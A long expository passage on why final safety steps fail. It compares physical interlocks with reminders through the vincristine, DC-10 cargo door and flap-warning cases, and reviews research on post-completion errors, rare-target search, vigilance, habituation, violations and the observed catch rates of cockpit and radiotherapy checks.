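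Hospitals were slow to adopt bags. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US charity, had been recommending them for years when it surveyed cancer clinics in 2012. *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* reports that only about half diluted vincristine in a bag or waited for confirmation that the spinal injection was over before sending the drug to the ward. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed syringe preparation from the drug's official instructions. By 2021, 94% of hospitals told ISMP that they always used a bag, according to a Joint Commission update (2023).

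ECRI's *Due to ISMP advocacy vincristine labeling and packaging changed* puts the known deaths from vincristine syringes at more than 140 and reports no wrong-route error with a minibag. The strength of this evidence depends on how many doses hospitals gave in minibags, which nobody seems to have counted. If minibags accounted for only 5% of doses and were as dangerous as syringes, the chance that all 140 deaths would involve syringes would be $0.95^{140}$, or less than one in 1,000. Hospitals that switched to minibags may have been more careful in other ways, and some errors surely went unreported. Even so, a great many minibag errors would have to be missing from the record to explain such a large difference.

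The danger hasn't disappeared worldwide. In March 2026 a children's hospital in Saitama, Japan, announced that three patients had developed severe nerve damage after spinal injections in 2025. One had died and two were on ventilators. Tests found vincristine in the spinal fluid of all three, according to *埼玉県立小児医療センターの報道に関する対応状況について* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The hospital's investigators found no fault in how staff gave the injections, and the hospital went to the police because it could not rule out a crime. Saitama Shimbun's *埼玉県立小児医療センター、髄腔内注射再開へ* (2026) reported in June that the hospital would resume spinal injections in July with new precautions, including double checks. Until somebody establishes how the drug got there, the case isn't evidence for or against any particular safeguard. A double check would help prevent a mix-up but probably not a deliberate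 act by one of the checkers.

Engineers have also redesigned the syringe fitting, so that spinal equipment with the new fitting, sold as NRFit, does not connect to equipment made for veins. A hospital in Adelaide, Australia, was developing a similar fitting in 2002, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. The problem extends well beyond vincristine. *Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia due to occlusion alarm misinterpretation* cites a review that found 130 reported misconnections of spinal, epidural and nerve lines between 1999 and 2019. In 33 of them, a drug meant for a vein went into the spinal fluid.

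The fitting is a true interlock against connecting the wrong syringe, but it cannot detect what is in the syringe. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid*, a 2026 case report and review, points out that the fitting may not protect a patient when someone mistakes one vial for another. Tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding, can come in vials that look like those of a spinal anaesthetic. A doctor who picks up the wrong vial can fill a spinal syringe from it, and the syringe will still fit the spinal needle.

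### The DC-10's cargo door

On most airliners of the early 1970s, the doors worked like plugs, and cabin pressure pushed them more tightly shut. The cargo doors of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outwards, so the latches had to hold them shut against the pressure.

To close the rear cargo door, a ground worker first pressed a switch, and an electric motor turned hooks around rollers on the door sill. If the hooks turned far enough, pressure could not force them open again. The worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins into place behind the hooks and closed a small vent flap. If the hooks had not turned far enough, the pins would hit them and the handle would not go down. The flap would stay open, and the aircraft would not pressurise.

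This was designed as an interlock, but the rods between the handle and the pins could bend. A worker who pushed hard enough could force the handle down and close the flap without moving the pins into place, and the warning light in the cockpit would go out.

A worker in Detroit did this with his knee on 12 June 1972. He noticed that the flap was slightly crooked and showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft go. At nearly 12,000 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door blew off. The pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down into the hold, damaging the control cables that ran through the floor. The pilots managed to land, and all 67 people on board survived.

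The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle and the vent flap unless the pins were in place. It also recommended putting vents in the cabin floor so that a lost door would not make the floor collapse. The FAA could have made changes compulsory, but it let the manufacturer handle the matter through service bulletins to airlines.

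One of these bulletins added a viewing port, about an inch across, for checking one of the locking pins. A diagram beside it showed what a safe and an unsafe pin looked like. This safeguard depended on someone doing the check. Another bulletin repaired the interlock itself by adding a metal support plate to stop the mechanism from bending.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. Its rear cargo door came off a few minutes into the flight, the floor collapsed and severed the controls, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records showed that workers had fitted the door's support plate before delivery, but the plate was missing. Somebody had also adjusted the locking pins in the wrong direction, so the handle closed easily even though the hooks had not fully turned, and the cockpit warning light went out too early.

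Nobody looked through the viewing port. The ground worker who closed the door in Paris had not been told what the port was for, and he couldn't read the notices beside it, which were in English and Turkish. The French investigators listed the missing inspection among the causes and added that the port was too small to inspect through easily.

The FAA then ordered a redesigned lock whose handle could not close unless the latches were properly in place. In 1975 it also ordered manufacturers to make the floors of large airliners able to survive a sudden hole in the hold. These were roughly the two changes the NTSB had asked for in 1972. The DC-10 carried passengers for another four decades without a second crash of this kind. Two doors had blown off in the type's first three years of service, so the later record is good evidence that the redesign worked. We can't tell from it how much of the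 improvement came from the lock, because the FAA required the floor changes soon afterwards and airlines were by then paying close attention to the door.

### Take-off without flaps

Before take-off, pilots extend panels at the front and back of the wings, called slats and flaps, so that the wings can lift the aircraft at low speed. A pilot sets them with a lever, and the crew confirm the setting with a checklist. If they forget both steps, a horn and a recorded voice should warn them when they push the throttles forward. The engines still deliver full power, so the warning does not prevent a take-off attempt as an interlock would.

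On 16 August 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted and crashed, killing 156 people. The NTSB found that the pilots had not carried out the taxi checklist, which included checking the flaps. Air traffic controllers had changed their runway while they taxied, and the pilots were busy working out whether they could use the new one.

The warning had no electrical power, and the NTSB could not determine why. Its circuit breaker may have tripped, failed, or been pulled. Some pilots of this type of aircraft were known to pull it because the warning could go off needlessly when they taxied on one engine.

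Twenty-one years later, on 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed at Madrid in much the same way, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had taxied out once and returned because the heater on a temperature probe, which should run only in flight, was running on the ground. Mechanics switched the heater off and released the aircraft. As the pilots prepared to leave again, the captain interrupted a checklist just before the flap item and asked the co-pilot to request permission to taxi. In the final check before take-off, the co-pilot read out the correct flap setting, although the flaps were not out.

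The warning again failed to sound. Spanish investigators could not establish why, but they noted that the same relay signaled to both the probe heater and the warning system whether the aircraft was on the ground. If that relay had failed, the hot probe was a sign that the warning would not work either, and the mechanics had stopped the heating without finding the fault.

After the Detroit crash, the manufacturer had advised airlines to test the warning before every flight, but Spanair did not require this. In October 2008 the European regulator made the test compulsory, so the remedy for a failed warning was another check for the crew to remember.

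A working warning does not guarantee safety either. In Buenos Aires in 1999, the pilots of a LAPA Boeing 737 heard the warning horn but did not realise what it meant, and carried on with the takeoff. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and 65 people died.

An interlock that kept the engines from reaching full power until the flaps were out would need to be extraordinarily reliable, because a false signal halfway down the runway could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. French regulators had a similar worry about a cockpit warning for the A320's engine covers, but the case against an interlock is much stronger because an unnecessary loss of power might kill the pilots rather than just distract them, as an unnecessary horn does.

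### Did interlocks do better than reminders?

| Safeguard | Last step | Reminders, checks and warnings tried | Physical change | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-site surgery | Confirm patient, procedure and site | Verification, marking, time-out | None in general use | 127 wrong surgeries reported in the US in 2024 |
| Vincristine | Attach the right drug to the spinal needle | Labels, wrappers, a second person | Infusion bags, incompatible fittings | No wrong-route error reported with a minibag |
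| DC-10 cargo door | Latch and lock the door | Cockpit light, viewing port | Redesigned lock, safer floor | No second crash of this kind |
| Flaps | Set the flaps before take-off | Checklist, horn, tests of the horn | None | Crashes in 1987 and 2008 with a silent horn |

In both cases with an effective physical change, the known disasters either stopped or continued only in places that had not made the change. Reminders have a worse record in all four cases. This agrees with safety engineers' rankings and with the A320, where more visible latches only roughly halved the rate of lost covers.

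Four famous cases are not a fair sample, though, and interlocks can fail. The original DC-10 lock was meant to be an interlock, but a man could unknowingly defeat it with his knee. In 1989 the forward cargo door of a United Airlines Boeing 747 opened near Hawaii, and nine passengers died. Ground staff had closed the door properly, but an electrical fault later drove the latches open, and the metal parts meant to block them were too weak.

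Interlocks also depend on people, but at an earlier stage. A pharmacist has to prepare the bag, and a factory worker should have fitted the plate on the Turkish DC-10 that crashed near Paris. A hospital can decide once to require the bag and then inspect whether its pharmacy complies, instead of relying on every doctor, however tired, at the bedside. But records of compliance can be wrong, as they were for the DC-10, whose paperwork was complete even though the plate was missing.

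Reminders may also have a poor record partly because people have to use them on harder problems. Designers can use the physical differences between a bag and a syringe to prevent mix-ups, but no such difference stops a scalpel from cutting the wrong knee. The table therefore does not show that a hospital could end wrong-site surgery by buying the right equipment.

### Failures that leave a report, and successes that don't

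All four histories rest mainly on failures, because investigators study crashes and deaths. When a nurse notices that a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg, or a warning horn leads a crew to stop a take-off, the team usually corrects the error and continues without an investigation. This selection bias can make a good check look useless.

The accidents at Detroit and Madrid show that a checklist and a warning can fail together, but not how often. Suppose crews forget the flaps 100 times, the horn stops 98 of those take-offs, and the other two end in crashes. Someone who reads only the crash reports will find that the horn failed every time, although it caught 98% of the errors.

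The same problem affects the Colorado finding that 72% of cases involved no time-out. It sounds like strong evidence for time-outs, but that depends on how often teams skipped them in operations that went well. Write $w$ for the share of wrong operations without a time-out and $s$ for the share of all operations without one. An operation without a time-out is then riskier than one with a time-out by a factor of

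$$R = \frac{w/(1-w)}{s/(1-s)}.$$

With $w$ at 72%, the answer could be almost anything:

- If teams skipped the time-out in 13% of all operations, as in the English study, skipping it made an error about 17 times as likely.
- If they skipped it in half, the factor is 2.6.
- If they skipped it in 72%, it made no difference at all.

The last two are plausible, since the Colorado reports began well before the protocol was compulsory. Even a large factor might not be due to the time-out, because teams that skip it may be careless in other ways. The same doubt applies to a more recent study of wrong-site surgery, described by the American College of Surgeons, in which staff had failed to follow a policy or protocol in 83.8% of cases.

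Reports also miss many of the failures. In a commentary on the Colorado study, Martin Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that its figures were "rates of reporting" and that self-reports which name the doctor understate how often the errors happen. Estimates of the true number have differed widely. Kwaan and colleagues estimated one wrong-site operation in 112,994, but their files held only cases that had reached a malpractice insurer. Stahel and colleagues cite another estimate of 1,300 to 2,700 cases a year in the United States, and a survey in which 25% of 138 neurosurgeons admitted cutting into the wrong side of a patient's head at some point in their careers.

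Figures from Texas suggest that the national count may leave out many cases. A *Dallas Morning News* investigation found at least 200 reported "never events" a year in Texas hospitals, and probably more, such as surgery on the wrong patient or body part and objects left inside patients, according to Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered* (2026). Fewer than one in ten Americans live in Texas, yet hospitals nationwide reported only 246 wrong surgeries and retained objects to the Joint Commission in 2024. The two counts may cover somewhat different events, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

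Missing reports could also make the physical changes look more effective than they are. Doctors may mistake a vincristine injury for the effects of the disease or of another drug. The three Saitama patients had their injections between January and October 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Patient Dies, 2 Critical after Injections at Hospital near Tokyo*, and the hospital did not suspend the treatment until November. A crashed airliner is much harder to overlook, so the DC-10's clean record after 1974 is more trustworthy than the minibag's.

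Stahel and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania study of 427 reports of wrong-site errors over 30 months, 56% of which were near misses. On those figures, staff stopped about 240 errors in time and missed about 190. In 31 cases, a formal time-out had failed to prevent the error. The real share that staff stopped was probably higher than 56%, because they have less reason to report an error that harmed nobody. The figures also don't show how many of the near misses the time-out caught, because a clerk, a nurse or the patient may have noticed many of them hours earlier.

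## Why do trained people miss or skip the last step?

Trained people know how to do a step and that they should do it, but they can still forget it at the moment it's needed, miss a fault in front of them, or decide the step isn't worth the trouble. Psychologists have mostly studied these failures separately, and the likely failure depends partly on the person's role. A technician can forget to fasten a latch, while the pilot who inspects it is more likely to look at the latch without noticing that it's unfastened, and either can deliberately skip a step.

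### Forgetting the step after the goal

People who photocopy a page often take the copy and leave the original on the glass. Psychologists call forgetting a step that remains after the main goal is complete a *post-completion error*. When cash machines paid out the money before returning the card, it was easy to forget the card. A technician who opens an engine cover to read the oil level can similarly forget to latch it, because that step comes after the reading.

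Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, attributed missed last steps to the limits of working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. Their volunteers played a computer game in which they switched on a tracking device, destroyed an enemy ship and then had to switch the device off. Some had to memorise letters as they played. Volunteers with a high memory capacity and no letters to remember forgot the last step about 15% of the time. Those with a low capacity who also had to memorise letters forgot it about 75% of the time.

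Interruptions at the wrong moment have a similar effect. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) analysed the errors of 31 students who ran a simulated doughnut machine. After each order, the students had to click a button to clean the machine before turning to another computer for the next order. During some orders, a 75-second arithmetic task took over the screen.

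| Interruption | Forgot to clean the machine | Did another step out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| Earlier in the order | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| None | 8.6% | 0.6% |

An interruption just before a step made students much more likely to forget the cleaning or to do another step out of order. It did not make them much more likely to forget to press the button that activated each part of the machine. Without an interruption, students hardly ever lost their place in the middle of the task but still forgot the cleaning about one time in 12. Li and colleagues suggest that each step in a routine prompts the memory of the next, and that an interruption disrupts this prompting. At the end of the task the prompt is already weak, because the screen looks finished and the next order is waiting. Pressing the activation button may depend less on the previous step, because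 it is an extra requirement of the machine rather than part of the natural sequence.

In a second experiment, the machine needed cleaning after only a third of the orders. At the start of each of those orders, the students had to click to acknowledge a notice telling them to clean the machine afterwards. They still forgot 27% of the time, compared with 16% across the first experiment. The experiments used different students, so the comparison is rough, but acknowledging a reminder several minutes early clearly did not stop them from forgetting.

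Li and colleagues also describe two attempts by other researchers to prevent the error in Byrne and Bovair's game. Byrne and Davis found that praise, reports of poor performance and retraining worked no better than practice alone. The error disappeared when they changed the game so that players had to do the step before reaching the goal. Chung and Byrne eliminated it with a signal that appeared just before the step, but an unchanging signal that appeared earlier had no reliable effect.

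These students had practised the task only a few times, so experienced technicians are unlikely to forget as many as one latch in 12. The pattern is more likely than the rates to apply to technicians. It suggests that a label on an engine cover telling staff to latch it, one of the A320 measures of 1999, was a weak remedy even for people who had read it.

### Meaning to come back

A technician who leaves a job unfinished has to remember to finish it later without a reminder. Psychologists call this *prospective memory*, and it can fail even in people who know what they should do.

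Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, tested whether people remember to return to an interrupted task. Volunteers took a quiz of 20 blocks of 11 questions, and five times the computer interrupted a block with a different one. When the interrupting block ended, they were supposed to press a key to return to the unfinished one. They had practised this and could repeat the instruction. The interruptions lasted less than two minutes, but the volunteers went back only 48% of the time. Afterwards they said they had understood the rule but had not thought of the unfinished block.

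A four-second pause before the interruption raised the volunteers' return rate to 65%. The rate was the same when a message during the pause asked them to remember to return, so the message added nothing. Changes at the end of the interruption helped more. With a pause of 8 to 12 seconds before the next block, volunteers returned 88% of the time. In a separate experiment, the words "End of interruption" raised the rate from 52% to 90%.

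Dodhia and Dismukes concluded that people move on to new work before they can take stock of the old. About half of the successful returns to the old work came after the next block of questions had begun, all of them during its first question.

The pilots in the 1987 Detroit crash were in this position, with a runway change and other tasks coming up when they should have been setting the flaps. The Bilbao technicians who could not say why they had omitted the latches may have had a similar lapse, though there are other possible explanations. Heathrow fits less well, because the two technicians there remembered to go back and latch the doors but went to the wrong aircraft.

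### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Forgetting explains omitted final tasks better than it explains failed checks. The Heathrow co-pilot remembered to do his walk-round but didn't notice the open doors, a fault that most pilots never encounter.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked untrained volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. They also decided more quickly that nothing was there when tools were rare.

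Observers may miss rare things because they see less well or because they demand more evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Take the catch rate $c$ and the share of harmless cases that raise a false alarm, $f$, and let $z$ convert each proportion into a distance along a bell curve. *Sensitivity*, the ability to tell the target from everything else, and the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the observer demands, are then

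$$d' = z(c) - z(f), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(c) + z(f)\,].$$

Suppose a screener with a sensitivity of 2 examines 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a knife. With a neutral criterion of zero, the screener catches 84% of the knives and wrongly stops 16% of the harmless bags, which means about two missed knives and 157 false alarms. If the screener raises the criterion to 0.5, there are about three missed knives and 66 false alarms. With the same sensitivity, the screener makes less than half as many mistakes overall but misses more knives.

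So demanding more evidence can be sensible when the target is rare. If $b$ is the base rate, a person trying to keep the total cost of mistakes low should say yes only when the evidence is at least

$$\frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

times as likely with a target present as without one. At a base rate of 1%, and with both mistakes equally bad, the evidence has to favour a target by 99 to 1. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even evidence is enough. Screeners get into trouble when they adjust to how rare the target is without adjusting enough to what a miss would cost.

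Experiments suggest that people miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter, a very large shift, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

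Caruso and colleagues also give reasons to suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect. Observers shifted more when experimenters told them after each picture whether they had been right, and few inspectors get feedback that quickly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

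The most convincing evidence that people miss rare targets more often comes from a working clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, took 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, and added them to a hospital's normal workload over several months, with the radiologists' consent. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to a news summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013). Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening. That is a guess from one study of fairly subtle cancers, and radiologists in a special session may also concentrate harder because they know they are being tested.

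Newly trained airport screeners also tend to miss weapons more often when weapons are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave screeners five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding weapons in the fourth set, and that some of this improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Practice may explain part of the later improvement.

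Not every experiment finds that rarity increases misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Some laboratory misses also seem to come from haste rather than poor searching, since observers who could correct their last answer caught some of their own mistakes.

When an inspection covers many kinds of fault, the rarity of each kind may matter as much as the rarity of faults overall. In a mobile game about airport screening, players searched bags for 78 kinds of forbidden item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Similarly, a pilot who regularly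 finds worn tyres and small leaks could still be poor at finding open latches.

Training people to miss fewer rare targets has proved difficult. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the number of rare targets found. That remedy gave observers occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers inserted known targets into a search for rare letters and told observers afterwards whether they had found them. This also reduced misses, but the benefit was greatest for the kind of letter the researchers had inserted.

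### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a plain clock face with a single pointer that jumped one step every second. The pointer jumped two steps instead of one 12 times in each half hour, or about once in 150 jumps, and the watcher had to press a key each time.

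Mackworth reported in 1948 that watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second. The miss rate then stayed roughly the same until the two-hour test ended, so most of the decline happened within the first hour, even though anybody could do the task when fresh.

Later researchers have argued over how much of this *vigilance decrement* is fatigue and how much is a change of criterion as watchers learn how rarely anything happens. It's also uncertain how far the result applies to inspections. Wolfe points out that a double jump lasts only an instant, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it. An open latch also stays in place, and a walk-round takes minutes, so the decrement probably contributes little to a pilot's lapse during one. Someone who has to watch a screen all day for a brief sign of trouble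 resembles Mackworth's watchers much more closely.

### Warnings that people have seen before

A warning is supposed to solve the problem of attention by drawing the eye at the right moment, but habituation works against it.

In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how volunteers responded to repeated computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It declined less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Users heeded the permission warnings less and less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings changed their appearance.

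The field experiment matters more here than the brain scans because it showed that people's decisions changed too. A weaker brain response alone might only mean that a person recognises a familiar message faster, which would do no harm.

Some warnings still work after they become familiar. In a 2013 study, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown in everyday use of Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but no more than about a quarter of either browser's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. Design and context evidently affect whether people heed a warning. But like approval rates, these figures don't show how often people chose wrongly. Many warnings about insecure connections were false alarms, so clicking past one was often the right decision.

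### Shortcuts that work

The failures described so far happen to people who mean to do the step properly. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason separated these errors from violations, in which the person chooses not to follow the procedure. A *slip* or *lapse* occurs when someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly or forgets part of it. A *mistake* occurs when the plan itself is wrong, as when a doctor confidently orders the wrong drug. Reason traced errors mainly to how people handle information, and violations mainly to motives, attitudes and the surrounding organisation. Better cues can therefore help someone who forgets the step, but they do little for someone who knows about it and sees no point in it.

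Many violations have a reason that colleagues would accept. Technicians clipped up the A320's low-hanging latches to prevent injuries, and pilots disconnected the MD-82's take-off warning to stop needless alarms. Both groups disabled a safeguard to remove a danger or nuisance they met every day, and they had probably never seen the kind of accident that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how such choices add up. In his model, people work within three boundaries: one where the organisation goes broke, one where the workload becomes more than people will put up with, and one where accidents happen. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and workers look for easier ways of doing it. Both pressures push work towards the accident boundary. People feel these pressures every day but may not know where that boundary is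 until they have crossed it.

Rasmussen added that layered defences make the boundary harder to see. If a technician skips a step and someone later catches the mistake, nothing bad happens, and the technician concludes that the step was unnecessary. Meanwhile, the pilot may be learning that technicians always latch the doors, so each has reason to be less careful as long as the other stays careful.

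The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers found grounds to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She concluded that the engineers and managers had followed their organisation's rules in these decisions, so individual rule-breaking could not explain the disaster.

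One person's experience is a poor guide to rare risks because there is never enough of it. If a shortcut causes an accident once in 100,000 uses, a technician who takes it 200 times a year for 30 years will take it 6,000 times and has a 94% chance of retiring without an accident. A group of 1,000 technicians who did the same would have about 60 accidents on average, but nearly all of them could truthfully tell a new recruit that the shortcut had never caused them an accident in 30 years.

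### Did the person forget or choose?

An investigator who finds an open latch cannot tell from the latch why somebody left it open. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason set out a sequence of questions for deciding how far a person is to blame:

- Did the person intend the act, and did they intend the harm?
- Had they taken alcohol or drugs?
- Did they knowingly break a procedure, and was that procedure available, correct and workable?
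- Could someone with similar training and experience have done the same in the same circumstances?
- Did they have a history of unsafe acts?

The fourth question is the *substitution test*, which Reason took from the psychologist Neil Johnston. Investigators often ask the person's colleagues whether they might have done the same. If the colleagues honestly answer yes, the investigator should look at the job before blaming the individual.

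An investigator who asked only what a colleague would have done would treat nearly every rare lapse as a personal failing. If every technician forgets one latch in 1,000, a colleague in the same place on the same night would almost certainly have remembered it. But the colleague *could* have forgotten, and over a few years probably will forget one somewhere. In the doughnut experiment, 20 of the 31 students forgot the last step at least once in 11 orders.

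How often someone leaves out the step is also a clue to why. Li and colleagues excluded two students who never cleaned the machine after an order, because they had probably never understood that they should. People who leave out a step now and then are more likely to be forgetting it, while those who leave it out every time may not know about it or may have decided against it. To find out which it was, an investigator has to watch ordinary work or examine jobs that ended well. Asking afterwards may not help, since people who forget a step often can't explain why.

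The Heathrow accident involved several kinds of failure. Leaving the doors down and unlatched was a violation, but by one colleague's account most technicians would have done the same, so it passes the substitution test. Stopping at the wrong aircraft was a slip, and a familiar one among the maintenance staff. Deciding that somebody else must have latched the doors was a mistake of reasoning. These failures need different remedies, which a single label such as "human error" or "failure to follow procedure" would obscure.

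The substitution test also has a weakness. It shows whether conduct was normal, but a dangerous shortcut can be normal. If most technicians leave doors unlatched, singling out two of them does little good, and the airline has a much bigger problem than if only those two did it.

### Is "non-compliance" an explanation?

Some safety researchers would rather drop the idea of non-compliance. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel distinguishes *work-as-imagined*, the job that managers and procedure writers have in mind, from *work-as-done*. In practice, workers face missing tools, conflicting goals and too little time, so they constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency. Hollnagel argues that these adjustments usually work, and that investigators notice them only when they end badly. Sidney Dekker argues that calling an act a violation only compares it with a document, and that investigators still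 have to find out why it made sense to the person at the time.

Figures on skipped surgical time-outs mean little without knowing how often teams skip the time-out when nothing goes wrong. If staff break a rule nearly as often in uneventful jobs as in accidents, firing those who had the accidents would barely reduce the rule-breaking.

Others reply that individuals are to blame for some violations. The American doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. Many doctors did not wash their hands reliably, long after hospitals had taught them why it mattered and put dispensers within reach. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties, including short suspensions, for clinicians who persistently ignored well-supported safety practices such as hand washing and the surgical time-out. The penalties would apply only if the practice prevented serious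 harm, the hospital had trained staff and made compliance practical, and someone audited compliance fairly.

Dekker objects that somebody still has to decide which violations deserve punishment, and that person usually has power over the worker and knows how badly things turned out. Punishment may also teach staff to keep quiet about their mistakes. This is a serious problem for last-line checks, because an organisation learns about near misses mainly from people willing to admit that they missed a step, such as closing a latch.

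Neither side's argument covers every case. The threat of a penalty might persuade a surgeon who thinks time-outs are a waste of time, and if colleagues in the same hospital manage to hold them, it is hard to argue that the rule doesn't fit the actual work. But a penalty can't make a technician remember a forgotten step, or make an open latch easier to see from a standing position. In Byrne and Davis's experiment, telling people how badly they were doing worked no better than letting them practise. United Airlines asked the FAA to deal with human error instead of the design of the engine covers, but nobody had shown how to do that.

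## How often do checks miss errors, and does a second checker help?

Accident reports can't show how often a check works. To find out, someone has to watch ordinary work and count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss. Researchers have done this in airline cockpits and on hospital wards, while engineers in the nuclear industry have mostly had to estimate. Their results are also relevant to the usual remedy for an unreliable check, adding a second person.

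### Sixty ordinary flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports a NASA study of 60 normal flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat. He noted every departure from the airline's procedures he could see, however small, and whether either pilot caught it.

He counted 899 deviations, or about 15 per flight. The crews corrected or at least mentioned 18% of them, but the share varied enormously with the kind of deviation:

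| Deviation | Times seen | Times caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Required call-out late or missing | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Checklist used to make the settings instead of confirming them | 48 | 1 (2%) |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 (1%) |

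The top three rows are mistakes in operating the aircraft, and the bottom three are lapses in the checks that should catch such mistakes. Pilots are normally supposed to set the switches from memory and then use the checklist to verify them. A pilot who instead sets each switch while reading the checklist ends up with the right settings but never double-checks them. Nothing visibly goes wrong, so the other pilot has little reason to object.

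The 18% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Of the late or missing call-outs, 140 were those due when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and the autopilot usually levelled off correctly anyway. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on about half of the flights and found that 89% of deviations had no visible effect. They also thought that pilots deviated on well under 1% of opportunities to do so.

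The row on wrongly set systems is probably the most relevant to a last-line check, because a wrong switch resembles an open latch. Crews caught about half of these errors. They also did badly in some serious situations. On 11 unstable approaches, where the aircraft's speed or path was not yet under proper control, the monitoring pilot omitted a required call-out. Eight of these approaches were still unstable after the point by which the crew should have stabilized or abandoned them.

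These catch rates are rough. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could check his counts, and he had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. He also couldn't count errors that he and the crew all missed, which would make the true catch rate lower. Dismukes and Berman cite two other studies with higher rates, 36% on airline flights and 63% in a simulator. They suspect the difference is partly because they counted even trivial deviations.

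Captains also caught more of the flying pilot's deviations when monitoring than first officers did (27.9% versus 12.1%). First officers may notice fewer deviations, or they may notice them and keep quiet because pointing out every small slip can make the cockpit tense. Either way, the second checker provides no protection against those errors.

A crew can also miss the same error in several checks. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation control set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight preparations, the checklist before engine start and the checklist after take-off. They then misread the warning that the cabin was losing pressure, and passed out as the aircraft climbed. All 121 people on board died.

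Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe how a competent pilot might recheck only part of a panel. The captain glances over six switches and two rotary selectors, and everything seems to be in its usual place. When the first officer reads out the checklist item on pressurisation, the captain looks at one selector and replies that it is set. That reply counts as a second check of the whole panel, although the captain looked again at only one selector. In the NASA report, Dismukes and Berman recommended a separate response for each component.

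### Several different checks in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy clinics run many checks before and during treatment because an error in the dose or the target can injure the patient. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues compared how well the common checks detect errors. They used incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported voluntarily. None had harmed a patient, but the researchers graded each by how much harm it could have done and worked out which checks could have stopped the serious ones.

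In an early account of the work, Medical Xpress (2011) reported that the researchers had gathered about 4,000 near misses, 290 of which could have led to serious harm. About six common checks, used together, would have prevented more than 90% of those 290.

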